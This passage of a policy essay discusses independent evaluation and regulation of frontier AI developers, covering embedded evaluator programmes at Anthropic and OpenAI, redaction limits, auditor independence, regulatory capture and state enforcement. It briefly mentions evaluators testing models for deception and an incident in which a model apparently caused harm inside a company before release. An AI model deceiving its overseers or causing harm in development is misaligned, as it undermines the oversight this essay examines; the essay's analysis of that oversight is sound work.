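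Evidence from another industry suggests that who pays the auditor matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. In the experiment, some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement did not necessarily come from the payment alone. Findings about AI risk are also harder to recheck than pollution readings.

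Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to need the contract, but it also has a business partnership with Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, said in 2025 that it had taken no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some gave it free access to models and computing credits.

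In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's, according to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can remove confidential information from their reports.

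Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

METR could also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully check METR's opinion. Giving a regulator a confidential, complete copy would solve much of this problem without helping competitors.

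A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop admitting them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Independence rules as strict as those for accountants would reduce the danger of cultural capture, but they might exclude many of the few people qualified to evaluate AI companies.

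OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

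The pilots are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people, who may publicly explain the limits on their work. If OpenAI can decline to renew the agreement, it can end a critical evaluator's work without dismissing them.

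Embedded evaluators can find problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo would benefit from more demand for this work, but its technical point is sound because a model can do harm inside a company before it is released to the public.

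Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, and the bank cannot remove them. But a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they watched. A law that gave AI evaluators similar authority should therefore also rotate them between developers.

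### Would a central regulator invite capture?

Ball argues that a central AI regulator would be a poor choice practically and politically. Developers, their competitors and industries threatened by AI would all have reason to fight for control of a single agency with power over every frontier model. A company that captured the agency could weaken the rules for the whole country at once.

The Minerals Management Service collected royalties from offshore oil companies and also regulated their safety, and government investigators found that some of its staff had accepted gifts from the industry. The Obama administration split up the agency after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. CAISI has a similar mix of duties, since it tests frontier models and is also the industry's main contact in government. Separating those jobs would be a sensible precaution.

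The objection is weaker as an argument for having no regulator. Companies can already influence the White House and the officials who negotiate testing agreements, with fewer published rules to stop them. Private auditors do not remove the problem either, because companies could try to capture whoever licenses the auditors. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a weakly captured agency still leaves the public better off than no agency.

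State authority offers some protection if federal regulation fails. Suppose a federal regulator and three states each have a 30% chance of adopting ineffective rules. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all four fail is:

30% × 30% × 30% × 30% = 0.8%

The real figure would be much higher, because the same companies lobby everywhere and states copy one another's laws, as New York copied California's. Having more regulators also raises the chance of a bad rule. If each of four regulators independently had a 10% chance of adopting a needlessly harmful rule, the chance that at least one would do so would be 34%.

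Consumer finance provides a precedent. After federal agencies overrode state mortgage laws, Congress passed a law in 2010 that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, left room for stricter state rules and let state attorneys general enforce some of the federal ones. The Supreme Court let the president fire the bureau's director at will in 2020, and the Trump administration sharply reduced the bureau's work in 2025, but the states kept their powers. The FRONTIER Act would similarly let state attorneys general enforce federal AI rules, but its July version would not have let states strengthen a weak federal standard on audits or incident reporting.
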